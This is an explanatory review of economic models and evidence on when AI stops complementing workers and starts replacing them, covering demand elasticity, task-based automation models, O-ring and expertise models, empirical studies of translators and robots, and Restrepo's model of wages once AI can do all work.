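# Detecting when AI shifts from complementing workers to replacing them

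## What it means for AI to complement or replace workers

Economists say that artificial intelligence (AI) complements a group of workers when more or better AI raises the demand for their labour, and substitutes for them when it lowers that demand. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, gives an example of each. Self-checkout machines substitute for cashiers, while autopilot complements pilots, whose work becomes more valuable as the system improves.

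The shift is the change from AI mainly complementing people to AI mainly substituting for them. Judging whether it has happened requires first naming a level: a task, an occupation, a firm or a whole economy. A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, such as drafting a translation of one page. A job consists of many tasks, a firm employs people in many jobs, and in an economy, firms win customers from each other.

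The same tool can have opposite effects at different levels. Translation software may replace translators at drafting, raise the number of pages each one finishes in a day, and shrink the occupation because fewer translators can meet the demand. It may still raise wages across the economy, since cheaper translation leaves its buyers with more money to spend on things other people make. That adjustment can be slow and painful. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the standard models move displaced workers straight into other work, while real workers go through unemployment and often have the wrong skills for the vacancies. The effect also depends on how work is organised. When machines took over handling cash, bank tellers moved to serving customers.

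### Ten translators

Suppose ten translators each finish ten pages a day, enough to meet daily orders for 100 pages. An AI tool then halves the labour each page takes, so each translator can finish twenty. If customers still want 100 pages, five translators can do the work. If orders rise to 150 pages, there is work for seven and a half. At 200 pages all ten keep their jobs, and at 300 there is work for fifteen. The same tool is therefore a substitute for translators if orders rise less than twofold and a complement if they rise more.

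The economist James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, put this into a short formula:

L = D(p) / A

L is the number of workers, A is output per worker, and D(p) is the quantity that customers buy at price p. In a competitive market with wages held constant, doubling A halves the price. What happens to jobs then depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which orders rise when the price falls by one per cent. For a small improvement in the technology, each one per cent rise in A changes employment by the elasticity minus one, in per cent. Above an elasticity of 1 jobs grow, and below it they shrink. For the ten translators, with an elasticity that stays constant as the price halves, the results are:

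| Price elasticity of demand | Pages ordered per day | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 141 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 200 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 14.1 |

In Bessen's example, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the industry needed more than three times the labour. Later, the American broadwoven textile industry shrank from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to about 16,000 in 2011. Imports explain some of the loss, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in such industries to technology and changing demand. People with few clothes buy a lot more when cloth gets cheap, but this effect weakens as their wardrobes fill. AI can therefore shift from complementing workers to replacing them simply because customers want little more of what the workers produce, which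 makes the shift hard to date by tracking what AI can do.

The translator example makes some optimistic assumptions. It treats the AI as free and assumes that agencies pass the whole saving on to customers; if they don't, the price falls by less than half and orders rise less. Its most important assumption is that every page still needs a person. Bessen's formula covers technology that makes workers more productive, and he sets aside automation that replaces them completely. Once AI can deliver finished pages alone, orders can rise tenfold without agencies hiring any translators.

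*The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change* (Carpena and Galle, 2026) presents a model of the whole labour market. In the model, better machines raise the demand for workers in an occupation when the elasticity of demand for what the occupation makes is larger than the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily producers swap one for the other when their relative prices change.

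### Five events that need not coincide

"AI has started to replace workers" can refer to any of these:

- At some task, people add nothing to what AI does alone.
- Employment in an occupation falls.
- Wages fall, in one occupation or across the economy.
- The labour share falls. This is the part of national or business income paid for work, as opposed to profits, rent and interest.
- Workers lose bargaining power, the ability to obtain better pay or terms because the employer would lose something without them.

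A person may add nothing to an AI's first draft and still have a secure job, because the job also includes talking to clients and taking responsibility for the result. Conversely, in the translator example with flat demand, the workforce shrinks by half even though a person still works on every page.

Employment and wages can move in opposite directions. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compared two American clerical occupations that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. The number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson propose that computers took over the simple parts of bookkeeping, so the remaining work required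 more expertise and fewer people qualified for it. In stockrooms, they argue, computers took over the skilled parts and left work that almost anyone could do. The pattern holds across the 303 occupations they tested, although they concede that saturated demand could also explain why the better-paid occupations shrank. A researcher who looked only at pay would have concluded that computers were good for bookkeepers and bad for stock clerks, the opposite of what headcounts alone would suggest.

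Wages can also rise while the labour share falls, so rising pay does not prove that labour is holding its position. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models firms that use AI as a separate kind of capital. With the workforce and other capital held fixed, ten per cent more AI raises output by 1.38 per cent and wages by 0.35 per cent. Because wages grow more slowly than output, the labour share falls by about one per cent. In this model, the share falls whenever the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is above 1, while wages fall only when it is above roughly 3. Yango assumed a value of 2, so the percentages illustrate what could happen rather than measure actual effects.

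Workers can lose bargaining power before any of them loses a job. A translation agency that can get a usable draft from a machine has less to fear from a translator who threatens to leave, and the translator may not find this out until they ask for a raise. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a newsletter from June 2026, describes a later stage, when pay falls. One subtitle translator told the paper that a big agency had paid $5 per minute of video for translation from scratch, but cut the rate to $1.50 when it began sending out machine drafts for correction. The agency still used human translators, but they would have had to work more than three times as fast to earn the same hourly pay, and translators told the paper that careful checking is slow and tiring.

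In the United States, translators' relative pay began to fall about a decade before their employment did. According to the same newsletter, their pay relative to the national average peaked around 2010, when Google Translate was spreading, and growth in their numbers became very slow at about the same time. Their numbers fell markedly only in the last five years, and their share of employment is now almost 20 per cent below its peak. Some companies have recently begun to drop the human check because they judge that a person adds too little to be worth paying for. That judgement depends on cost as well as quality, so it doesn't prove that a good translator would add nothing.

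### Why the date matters

A student who starts a three-year degree in 2026 needs to know how AI will affect the occupation from 2029 onwards. Today's vacancies are a poor guide if AI is about to shift from raising demand for workers in that occupation to reducing it. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a condition that a careers adviser could use: cheaper tasks expand an occupation when customers respond strongly to lower prices and technology cannot easily replace the human part of the work. Either part of this condition can stop being true before the student graduates.

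The right government policy also depends on whether AI complements or replaces workers. Subsidizing AI adoption helps workers whom AI complements but speeds up job losses among those it replaces, and retraining those workers for related jobs may only postpone the loss. Some proposals depend on acting early. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that states should tax AI before they come to depend mainly on AI capital for revenue, because a government that no longer relies on its citizens' work has less reason to look after them.

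That proposal rests on the argument that people's influence depends partly on being needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a future in which people remain well off, through share ownership or public payments, while the labour share falls towards zero and their say in economic decisions shrinks with it. The claim that political influence depends on work in this way needs its own evidence, separate from evidence that work is disappearing.

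### Comparing exposed and unexposed workers before and after a date

Much of the research on AI and jobs uses a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers pick a date, often the release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They then compare how employment changed after that date in a group whose work AI could affect a great deal and in a group whose work it could hardly affect. They often sort occupations into these groups by exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The score does not measure whether workers will gain or lose. If employment fell by 10 per cent in the exposed group and by 4 per cent in the other, researchers assume that employment in the exposed group would have fallen by 4 per cent without AI, so they estimate AI's effect at minus 6 percentage points.

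*Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) recounts the classic use of difference-in-differences in an appendix. David Card and Alan Krueger studied New Jersey's April 1992 minimum wage increase, from $4.25 to $5.05, by comparing fast-food employment there and in neighbouring Pennsylvania in February and again in November. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have moved alike without the change. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they check whether the groups moved alike beforehand.

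Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, applied the method to a large online platform for freelancers. They matched translators with construction designers of similar experience, pay and ratings, because they judged that ChatGPT could do little for construction design, and compared May–October 2022 with January–October 2023. Relative to the designers, translators accepted 9.0 per cent fewer jobs and earned 29.7 per cent less. In a separate matched comparison, web developers accepted 6.4 per cent more jobs and earned about 66 per cent more. The groups' trends did not differ significantly before ChatGPT's release, but the comparison covered only six months. The earnings figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. In the sample before matching, freelancers had no job in their main field in about four months out of five, and percentages calculated from logarithms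 are unreliable with so many zeros. The web developers' gain also reflects the models of 2023, which could do far less programming alone than current ones.

Qiao and colleagues also asked whether AI can shift from helping an occupation to hurting it. In their model, better AI helps freelancers up to an inflection point and hurts them after it. They added eleven more markets and looked separately at the release of ChatGPT's next version. Some markets gained after both releases, some lost after both, and some gained and then lost, but none lost and then gained, which fits a one-way shift. However, two releases a few months apart are weak evidence for a general rule. The model also leaves out new kinds of work, since AI affects freelancers in it only by shrinking their market and cutting their costs.

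The method fails when something else affects the exposed group at about the same time. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that the risk of unemployment in exposed American occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Interest rates were also rising that year. When the researchers ignored interest rates, they estimated a large effect of exposure after ChatGPT. The effect was no longer significant when they allowed exposed occupations to react differently to interest rates. They also doubt that any single release date separates a time before AI from a time after it, because the models improved continuously and employers base hiring partly on what they expect next.

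The pandemic can also distort estimates of AI's effect. Exposed occupations gained jobs in 2020 and 2021, when professional work moved online, and a later return to normal can look like job losses caused by AI. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) reports a negative effect on employment in a comparison over 2015–2024. Without the pandemic years, the estimate was 0.042 with a standard error of 0.114, which is indistinguishable from zero.

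Comparing areas that use AI to different degrees can help show whether it is replacing workers. In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) found that translator employment declined in parts of the United States that used Google Translate more. A nationwide shock to translators cannot by itself explain a difference between areas, but areas that use the app heavily may also differ from others in ways that affect translator employment.

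Even a flawless comparison measures only how AI affected one group relative to the other. If AI raised or lowered everyone's wages by the same amount, the comparison would show no effect. If displaced translators moved into construction design and pushed down pay there, the gap between the two groups would understate the harm to both.

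## Task-based models of automation and the signs they predict

Many economists use the task model, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) set out in *Automation and New Tasks*, to study how AI affects workers as a whole. The model shows how automation can either raise or lower wages.

### A line of tasks with a moving boundary

Task-based models represent all the work in an economy as a line of tasks running from 0 to 1. The tasks are ordered by how well they suit people rather than machines, so running a payroll lies near 0 and calming an angry client lies near 1. Firms give each task to labour or capital (machines and software, including AI), whichever is cheaper. If a task takes a person two hours at $30 an hour, a firm switches to software once that costs less than $60. The automation boundary, I, is the point on the line where work passes from machines to people. When I is 0.4, machines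 do 40 per cent of the tasks and people do the rest.

In the model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, defends this assumption with the example of a welding robot, which can fully replace a human welder at that one task. He concedes that the assumption fits less well where customers prefer to deal with a person. Machines and people can still complement each other across the economy, because making a product takes many tasks. A car needs a design as well as welds, so cheap robot welding can raise the demand for designers.

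Which tasks are automated depends on prices as well as on what machines can do. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn from data generated as the economy carries out each task, so people help train their replacements. In the model, people keep doing many tasks for a long time even though machines could do them, because computing power is expensive and machines are still inefficient at those tasks. A demonstration that AI can do a task is therefore weak evidence that firms will stop paying people to do it.

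In the simplest version of the model, the number of workers is fixed and all tasks have equal weight, meaning that buyers spend the same amount on each task whatever it costs. The labour share then equals the fraction of tasks that people do:

labour share = 1 − I

wage = (1 − I) × Y / L

Y is output and L is the number of workers. The second line follows from the first because the average wage is labour's share of output divided by the number of workers. If I rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the labour share falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Output must then grow by at least 20 per cent to keep the average wage from falling, because 0.6 divided by 0.5 is 1.2.

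### Three effects on the demand for labour

The fall in 1 − I is the displacement effect. Machines take over some tasks from people, and the same number of workers must share the tasks that remain. Automation also makes production cheaper, which expands output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. This productivity effect is the growth in Y.

The size of the productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machines are. With equal weights, output is

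Y = (aK / I)^I × (L / (1 − I))^(1 − I)

K is the number of machines and a is how much work each one does compared with a person. The formula spreads machines evenly over the automated tasks and workers evenly over the others. If the number of machines is fixed while I rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the results are:

| Cost of using labour, relative to machines, just before the change | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
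| 1.5 times as high | +2% | −15% |
| 3 times as high | +9% | −9% |
| 7.5 times as high | +20% | about 0 |
| 15 times as high | +28% | +7% |

In this example, wages fall by 9 per cent even though the machine does the task for a third of the cost of labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" for technologies with small savings, which displace workers without expanding output much. AI that saves firms little may therefore harm workers more than AI that saves firms a lot.

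When machines get better at tasks they already do, there is no displacement effect. If machines become twice as productive while I stays at 0.4, output and wages both rise by 32 per cent and the labour share doesn't change. Better AI can improve at automated tasks and take over new ones at the same time, so a general measure of AI progress does not predict whether wages will rise or fall.

The supply of machines matters just as much. If firms can buy as many machines as they like at an unchanged price, the machine that cut wages by 9 per cent in the table raises them by 25 per cent instead. Competition forces firms to pass on their savings, and the owners of machines earn no more per machine than before, so workers receive the whole gain. Autor and Thompson cite a general finding by Caselli and Manning that average wages generally rise with new technology when the capital stock can expand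 freely, but may not when it is fixed. The same AI could therefore hold wages down while computing capacity is scarce and raise them after firms have built more.

An average can hide large losses for some groups. In Restrepo's version, which has many groups of workers with different skills, a group can lose pay and jobs if machines take over its tasks, the savings are modest and its members cannot move to other tasks. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, wages first rise and then stagnate when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, because the spread of automation to more tasks cancels the gains from better machines. The economy needs a balanced mix of tasks, so it keeps producing the ones that machines are bad at, and this work generates the data needed to train machines to do them.

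New tasks can restore the demand for labour, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Programming and web design were such tasks in the twentieth century. In the simple model, new tasks appear at the top of the line while obsolete ones drop off at the bottom, so its length stays at 1. If N is the position of the top end, the labour share becomes N − I. When I rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and N from 1 to 1.1, the labour share is back at 0.6 and wages grow as fast as output. New tasks have this effect only if people have the advantage in them. If AI can do them from the start, machines take them on and the labour share does not recover.

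### Why cheaper capital alone cannot cut wages

Now suppose that machines take over no new tasks but become cheaper, so firms use more of them. This cannot reduce wages in a competitive economy with only two inputs, capital and labour, and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output.

The proof takes three steps. With constant returns, what one more machine adds to output depends only on the number of machines per worker. Hiring workers lowers that ratio, and since each additional machine adds less than the one before, a lower ratio makes the last machine more productive. Finally, the effect is symmetrical: if more workers make the last machine more productive, more machines make the last worker more productive. In symbols, where F is the production function and the subscripts show which inputs change,

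F_KL = −(K / L) × F_KK ≥ 0

In a competitive market, wages equal what the last worker adds to output, so they rise as capital grows, except in the extreme case where machines and workers are perfect substitutes. Wages then stay the same.

The elasticity of substitution determines how the gain is divided. When capital per worker rises by one per cent, output per worker rises by capital's share of income, in per cent, and wages rise by that share divided by the elasticity. If capital receives 40 per cent of income and capital per worker rises by ten per cent, the approximate changes are:

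| Elasticity of substitution | Output per worker | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +4% | +8% | +4% |
| 1 | +4% | +4% | 0 |
| 2 | +4% | +2% | −2% |
| 4 | +4% | +1% | −3% |

The labour share falls whenever the elasticity is above 1, but wages do not fall at any elasticity, so a falling labour share is a much more sensitive signal than falling wages. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that older growth models fixed the elasticity at 1, which keeps the labour share constant by construction, so economists needed a more flexible formula to account for the declines seen since the 1980s.

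The result for wages may not hold when there is a third input. Suppose AI and workers share a fixed stock of other capital, such as buildings and vehicles. Adding AI leaves less of that stock for each worker, so an additional unit of work adds less to output. If AI can easily replace people, this loss outweighs the benefit of working with more AI. In the simplest such model, wages fall when the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI exceeds 1 divided by the other capital's share of income. If that share is a third, the threshold is 3, which is about what Yango found. Yango considers elasticities that high implausible, but his evidence comes mostly from earlier automation. An AI system that can do a whole job unaided would be a much closer substitute for a worker than an industrial robot is.

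### Automation can lower the labour share at any elasticity

Restrepo shows that an elasticity of substitution below 1 does not mean labour's share is safe. The elasticity describes how firms respond to prices when the set of tasks that machines can do stays the same, but automation changes that set.

Suppose a firm pays 60 per cent of its income to workers and automates a tenth of their tasks, which directly cuts its labour share by ten per cent. If its tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the cheaper automated tasks take up a smaller part of its costs, which raises the labour share again. In Restrepo's formula, with savings of about 30 per cent per task and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, this recovers only about 0.9 per cent, leaving a fall of about 9.1 per cent. The recovery is always smaller than the direct loss, so automation lowers an adopting firm's labour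 share whatever the elasticity. It is harder to tell whether the national labour share rises or falls, because automation also changes wages elsewhere and moves business between firms.

A firm that automates may hire more people, since lower costs help it win customers. Restrepo points out that this job growth is to be expected and doesn't show what happened to total employment, because competitors may be losing the work. Higher sales per worker don't prove that the firm has become more productive either, since replacing people with machines leaves fewer workers to divide sales by.

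In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that a lower labour share would raise wages. The wage equals the labour share times output per worker, so wages rise if automation raises output per worker by a larger percentage than it lowers the share. They fit a production function to data from twelve industrialized countries and estimate that a one per cent fall in the American labour share would raise wages by about 2.4 per cent. They attribute 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

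The identity is sound, but Autor and Kausik's estimate is doubtful because their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which depends on the units. If they measured capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars and kept their other estimates, the logarithm would fall by about 7, enough to turn the American gain into a loss. They also assume competitive markets. If the labour share is falling because firms have gained the power to raise prices or hold down pay, they expect wages to fall with it. They estimate an elasticity of 0.92 for the United States, but in Restrepo's model an elasticity below 1 does not protect against automation.

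*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, a simulation study by Tritsaris (2025), also finds that wages and the labour share can move independently. In the simulations, the labour share depends mainly on capital per worker, while wages rise with the stock of knowledge.

### When the remaining human tasks become more valuable

In the models so far, firms assign each task separately. That is unrealistic for many jobs, because one badly done task can ruin the rest. The economist Michael Kremer based his 1993 O-ring theory on this idea, naming it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. As Alex Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the qualities of the tasks in such a job are multiplied together, not added.

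David Autor argued in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes, that more reliable machines raise the value of the human steps that remain. Suppose a job has five tasks and a worker does each one correctly nine times out of ten. All five go right 59 per cent of the time, and making the worker perfect at one task would raise this by 6.6 percentage points. If machines do the other four tasks perfectly, the same improvement would add ten points.

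Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers can spend the time they save on the tasks they keep. If a job again has five tasks and, for simplicity, quality is proportional to the time spent on each, a worker who hands one task to a machine has 25 per cent more time for each of the other four. This multiplies the combined quality of those four by 2.4. Before counting the machine's cost, the firm gains even if the machine does its task only 41 per cent as well as the worker did.

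The last task is much harder to automate. A worker who has handed over four tasks can put all their time into the fifth, so a machine must be five times as good as the worker originally was to take it over. To take over the fourth, it only needs to be 1.25 times as good. In this example, AI can improve a great deal while the worker keeps doing one increasingly valuable task. Once AI is good enough to do that task too, the worker has nothing left to contribute. Rising output from such a worker therefore doesn't guarantee that the next improvement in AI will help them.

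Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that scores which add up the automatable tasks in a job will overstate displacement when the tasks depend on each other. But the worker may not receive the gain. If many people could do the one remaining task, competition between them may keep its pay low even though the task has become essential.

Firms may also automate a task that people do better than AI. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model AI as able to run several neighbouring steps as an uninterrupted chain. For example, a person might be better than AI at the middle step of a three-step office procedure. If AI does only the first and last steps, someone has to check its output twice. If it does all three, one check at the end may be enough, and the time saved can outweigh a somewhat worse middle step.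 Being better than AI at a task therefore protects a worker less when AI already does the tasks on either side.

Demirer and colleagues report that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring steps, as their model predicts. But neighbouring steps often involve similar work, which could produce some of this pattern even without chaining.

### Which tasks go: easy ones or expert ones

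In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson explain why automation had opposite effects on bookkeepers and stock clerks, using a model that treats occupations as bundles of tasks ranked by the expertise they require. In this model, anyone who can do a difficult task can also do the easier ones, and a worker can enter an occupation only if they can do every task in it that machines have not taken over. Whether a worker qualifies therefore depends on the hardest remaining task.

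Suppose an occupation includes an easy, a moderately difficult and a very difficult task, along with some generic work that anyone can do. When machines take over the easy and moderately difficult tasks, each worker produces more, and pay rises because few other people can do the very difficult task that remains. When machines take over that task too, only the generic work is left, so anyone can enter the occupation. Employment jumps, and pay drops to the general level for unskilled work. Further automation raises pay in all unskilled occupations together but gradually moves workers from this one into others.

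In the model, automation raises an occupation's pay until the last expert task is automated, and then pay falls abruptly. Pay is therefore highest just before the drop, so the wage trend can't be used to predict it. Real occupations contain more varied expertise than the model allows, so a real fall would probably be more gradual.

To test the theory without judging each task themselves, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the rarity of the words in official job descriptions, reasoning that specialists develop their own vocabulary. "Arbitrage", for example, indicates more expertise than "profit". "Mop" also scored fairly high at first because people seldom write it, so they corrected the scores using a list of words familiar to ten-year-olds. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost and gained.

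The pattern of the two clerical occupations held for new tasks as well as lost ones. In occupations that gained expert tasks, relative pay rose and relative employment fell, while the reverse happened in those that gained easy tasks. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew in both jobs and pay, while those that lost tasks shrank in jobs but did not lose pay. Counting the tasks that AI can take over is therefore not enough to predict wages, which also depend on whether those tasks kept other people out of the occupation.

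Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's required expertise would have changed if it had lost every routine task it had in 1977. These calculated changes predicted the later changes in pay and employment, which makes it less likely that employers just rewrote job descriptions after pay had changed. But the study compares occupations over four decades, and much else changed in that time.

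### American robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2017) tested for the displacement effect of industrial robots by comparing US commuting zones, the areas within which people live and work, from 1990 to 2007. Robots spread faster in some industries than others, so an area that had many car workers in 1990 was more exposed than one with many food workers. The study measured each industry's exposure by how fast robots had spread in the same industry in Europe, to avoid confusing the effect of robots with the troubles of particular American industries.

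Employment and wages fell in areas more exposed to robots relative to less exposed areas. Employment and wage trends in the two groups had not differed before 1990, and the effect was distinct from those of Chinese and Mexican imports, offshoring and other computer equipment. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the published version, one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42 per cent nationally and the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points. That amounts to about 400,000 jobs, or less than 0.3 per cent of American employment. The 2017 working paper estimated declines of 0.25 to 0.5 per cent in wages and 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points in the employment share.

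The effects within exposed areas were larger than these national ones because when robots make cars cheaper, buyers everywhere benefit, while the job losses concentrate where the cars are made. Comparing areas cannot measure a benefit they all share, so the researchers estimated it with a model of trade between areas, which makes the national total less certain than the local losses. Since wages and employment fell together, the results fit a technology whose displacement effect exceeded its productivity effect. They don't show that AI will do the same, since AI affects different tasks and can spread without factories installing anything.

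### Displacement and new tasks since 1947

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated all three effects for the whole American economy. They started with growth in the wage bill, the total that employers pay for labour, and separated out the parts that came from rising productivity and from some industries growing at the expense of others. To estimate the movement of tasks, they took the change in each industry's labour share and removed what wages and the price of capital could explain, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.8. They counted any remaining fall in an industry's labour share over a five-year period as displacement and any remaining rise as reinstatement.

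The approximate contributions to annual growth in labour demand were:

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.5% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |

In the first four decades, new tasks replaced almost exactly what automation took away. In the next three, displacement was twice as large as reinstatement, and the gap added up to roughly a tenth of labour demand. The slowdown in productivity had a larger effect, reducing the annual growth of labour demand by about 0.9 percentage points, compared with about 0.35 for the combined change in displacement and reinstatement. This supports the worry about so-so technologies, since automation sped up while the productivity gains that should have compensated workers shrank.

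The method measures task movements only indirectly, so anything else that lowers the labour share within an industry, such as growing market power or moving labour-intensive work abroad, can look like displacement. If an industry automates some tasks and creates others in the same five years, the method records only the net effect, so displacement and reinstatement could both be larger than the table shows. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo found more displacement in industries that used more robots and more reinstatement in those with more new job titles, so the results are unlikely to reflect market power alone.

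For AI, such a decomposition would reveal a shift only after several years of data. It is still useful because it shows whether people find new tasks as AI takes over old ones, which exposure scores do not show.

### What each model predicts

Some of the models assume a constant workforce. For these, the table uses the assumption in Restrepo's version instead, that people work more when wages rise and less when they fall. The next section covers economies in which AI can do all work.

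| Change | Jobs | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper capital, two inputs, elasticity below 1 | Up | Up | Up |
| Cheaper capital, two inputs, elasticity above 1 | Up | Up | Down |
| More AI, with other capital fixed | Same direction as wages | Up if the elasticity is below about 3, otherwise down | Down if the elasticity is above 1 |
| Machines take over more tasks, fixed number of machines | Down in those tasks, otherwise same direction as wages | Down unless savings are large | Down |
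| Machines take over more tasks, unlimited machines at a constant price | Down in those tasks, up on average | Up on average, though some groups may lose | Down |
| Machines improve at tasks they already do, equal task weights | Up | Up | No change |
| New tasks in which people have the advantage | Up | Up | Up |
| O-ring job, some tasks automated | Up or down, depending on demand | Can rise | Up or down |
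| O-ring job, last human task automated | Down | No human work left to pay for | Down to zero in that job |
| Occupation loses its easy tasks | Down relative to other occupations | Up | Down in that occupation |
| Occupation loses its last expert task | Up at first, then slowly down | Down abruptly | No further change in that occupation |

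## Models in which AI can do all work

Most models in the previous section assume that some tasks can only be done by people. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what happens without such tasks. He assumes that the world develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. He also assumes that total computing power grows without limit. Firms need not use AGI for everything, because computing power used for one kind of work is not available for another. Computers can do physical work by controlling machines, and Restrepo counts the energy this uses as part of the computing.

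### From a product to a sum

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and doing science, must expand or become ever more costly if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts, judging court cases and, he suspects, academic economics, can stay fixed without becoming unaffordable as the economy grows.

He proves that firms eventually use AI for all bottleneck work, although people may work alongside it. If firms instead used AI for only some of this work and left the rest to people, computing power would keep growing while the number of workers did not. The human part would then hold the economy back, and its price would rise. Eventually an hour of human work would be worth more than the computing needed to do it, and firms would switch to AI. Comparative advantage, the principle that trading partners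 gain by specialising, does not prevent this. It gives people something worth doing but sets no minimum on what they earn, as Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*.

From then on, a worker's contribution is the computing they save. If AI needs four units of computing to match one worker, hiring that worker frees four units for use elsewhere. People and computers form a single pool, and with constant returns to scale, output is proportional to the size of the pool:

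Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is total computing power, H is the computing power it would take to reproduce everyone's work, and A is what one unit of computing power adds to output. Before AGI, output was more like a product of computing and labour, so more computers made each worker more valuable. After AGI, output is a sum of the two, and adding computers no longer has that effect. Any supplementary work that firms leave to people adds another term to the sum, but that term does not keep growing as computing power increases.

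Suppose an economy has 100 workers and two tasks, and its output is the square root of the product of the amounts done of each task. AI needs one unit of computing to match one worker at the first task and four units at the second.

| Computing power | Output if AI can do only the first task | Total wages if AI can do only the first task | Output if AI can do both | Total wages if AI can do both | Labour share if AI can do both |
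|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 400 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 400 | 200 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 2,600 | 100 | 4% |

If AI can do only the first task, increasing computing from 400 to 1,600 units doubles output and wages, and labour keeps half of all income. If AI can do both tasks, the same increase raises output more but does not raise wages.

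### The wage ceiling and the labour share

In Restrepo's model, the most a worker can earn is the value of the computing that would reproduce their work:

wage ≤ A × computing needed to match the worker at the most demanding task they can do

In the example, A is a quarter and everyone specialises in the second task, so each worker earns ¼ × 4 = 1. An employer would buy computing rather than pay more, and one who offered less would lose the worker to a rival. People in supplementary work that firms don't automate earn less than the ceiling, because if they earned more, firms would save money by automating their work.

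The ceiling does not fall to zero as computing becomes abundant, because each additional unit of computing still adds A to output. The economist Philip Trammell argues similarly in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that if a kilowatt-hour of electricity can do a person's job, a kilowatt-hour has become very valuable. General progress in AI does not lower the ceiling either. If AI came to need half as much computing for every task, each unit of computing would produce twice as much, and the two changes would cancel out. A group's ceiling falls when AI's efficiency improves faster at that group's work than at other work.

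The labour share has no such floor, because output keeps growing while wages do not. Restrepo's upper limit is

labour share ≤ H / (Q + H)

Suppose there are 4 billion workers, and reproducing the work of each takes 10^16 operations a second, the low end of the estimates he cites for the human brain. H is then 4 × 10^25. The limit is 50 per cent when total computing is also 4 × 10^25, and about 1 per cent when it is 4 × 10^27. At the high end of the estimates, 10^18 per person, total computing has to be a hundred times larger to give the same limits. The brain is only a rough guide, since H depends on how much computing AI needs to do the work.

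This limit applies only once AI has taken over all bottleneck work. In the example, the limit is 4 per cent with 10,000 units of computing, yet labour still receives half of income as long as AI can do only the first task. Even if the formula applied today, it would not rule out any plausible labour share. In January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI chips had the capacity of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 processors. At roughly 10^15 operations a second each, that is 1.5 × 10^22 operations a second, less than a two-thousandth of 4 × 10^25.

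### Scarce computing or missing algorithms

How wages reach the ceiling depends on what limits AI. If computing is scarce, AI may be able to do a task for years before firms find it worthwhile to use it. Firms automate a worker's tasks in order, starting with those that need the least computing. While people and AI share a task, pay follows the price of computing, which falls as computing becomes more plentiful. Once everyone has moved to other tasks, pay rises again. Pay for each skill therefore dips temporarily but changes without sudden jumps, and total wages rise throughout. In the example, if AI could do both tasks from the start, total wages would climb to 100 as computing grew to 400 units and then level off.

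If algorithms limit automation, firms have plenty of computing and automate each task as soon as someone works out how. Employment in that task drops at once. Pay may jump, or it may fall if the savings are small. When AI can do the last task that uses a skill, pay always drops, because until then only people with that skill could do the work. In the example, if AI becomes able to do the second task when there are 10,000 units of computing, total wages fall from 500 to 100.

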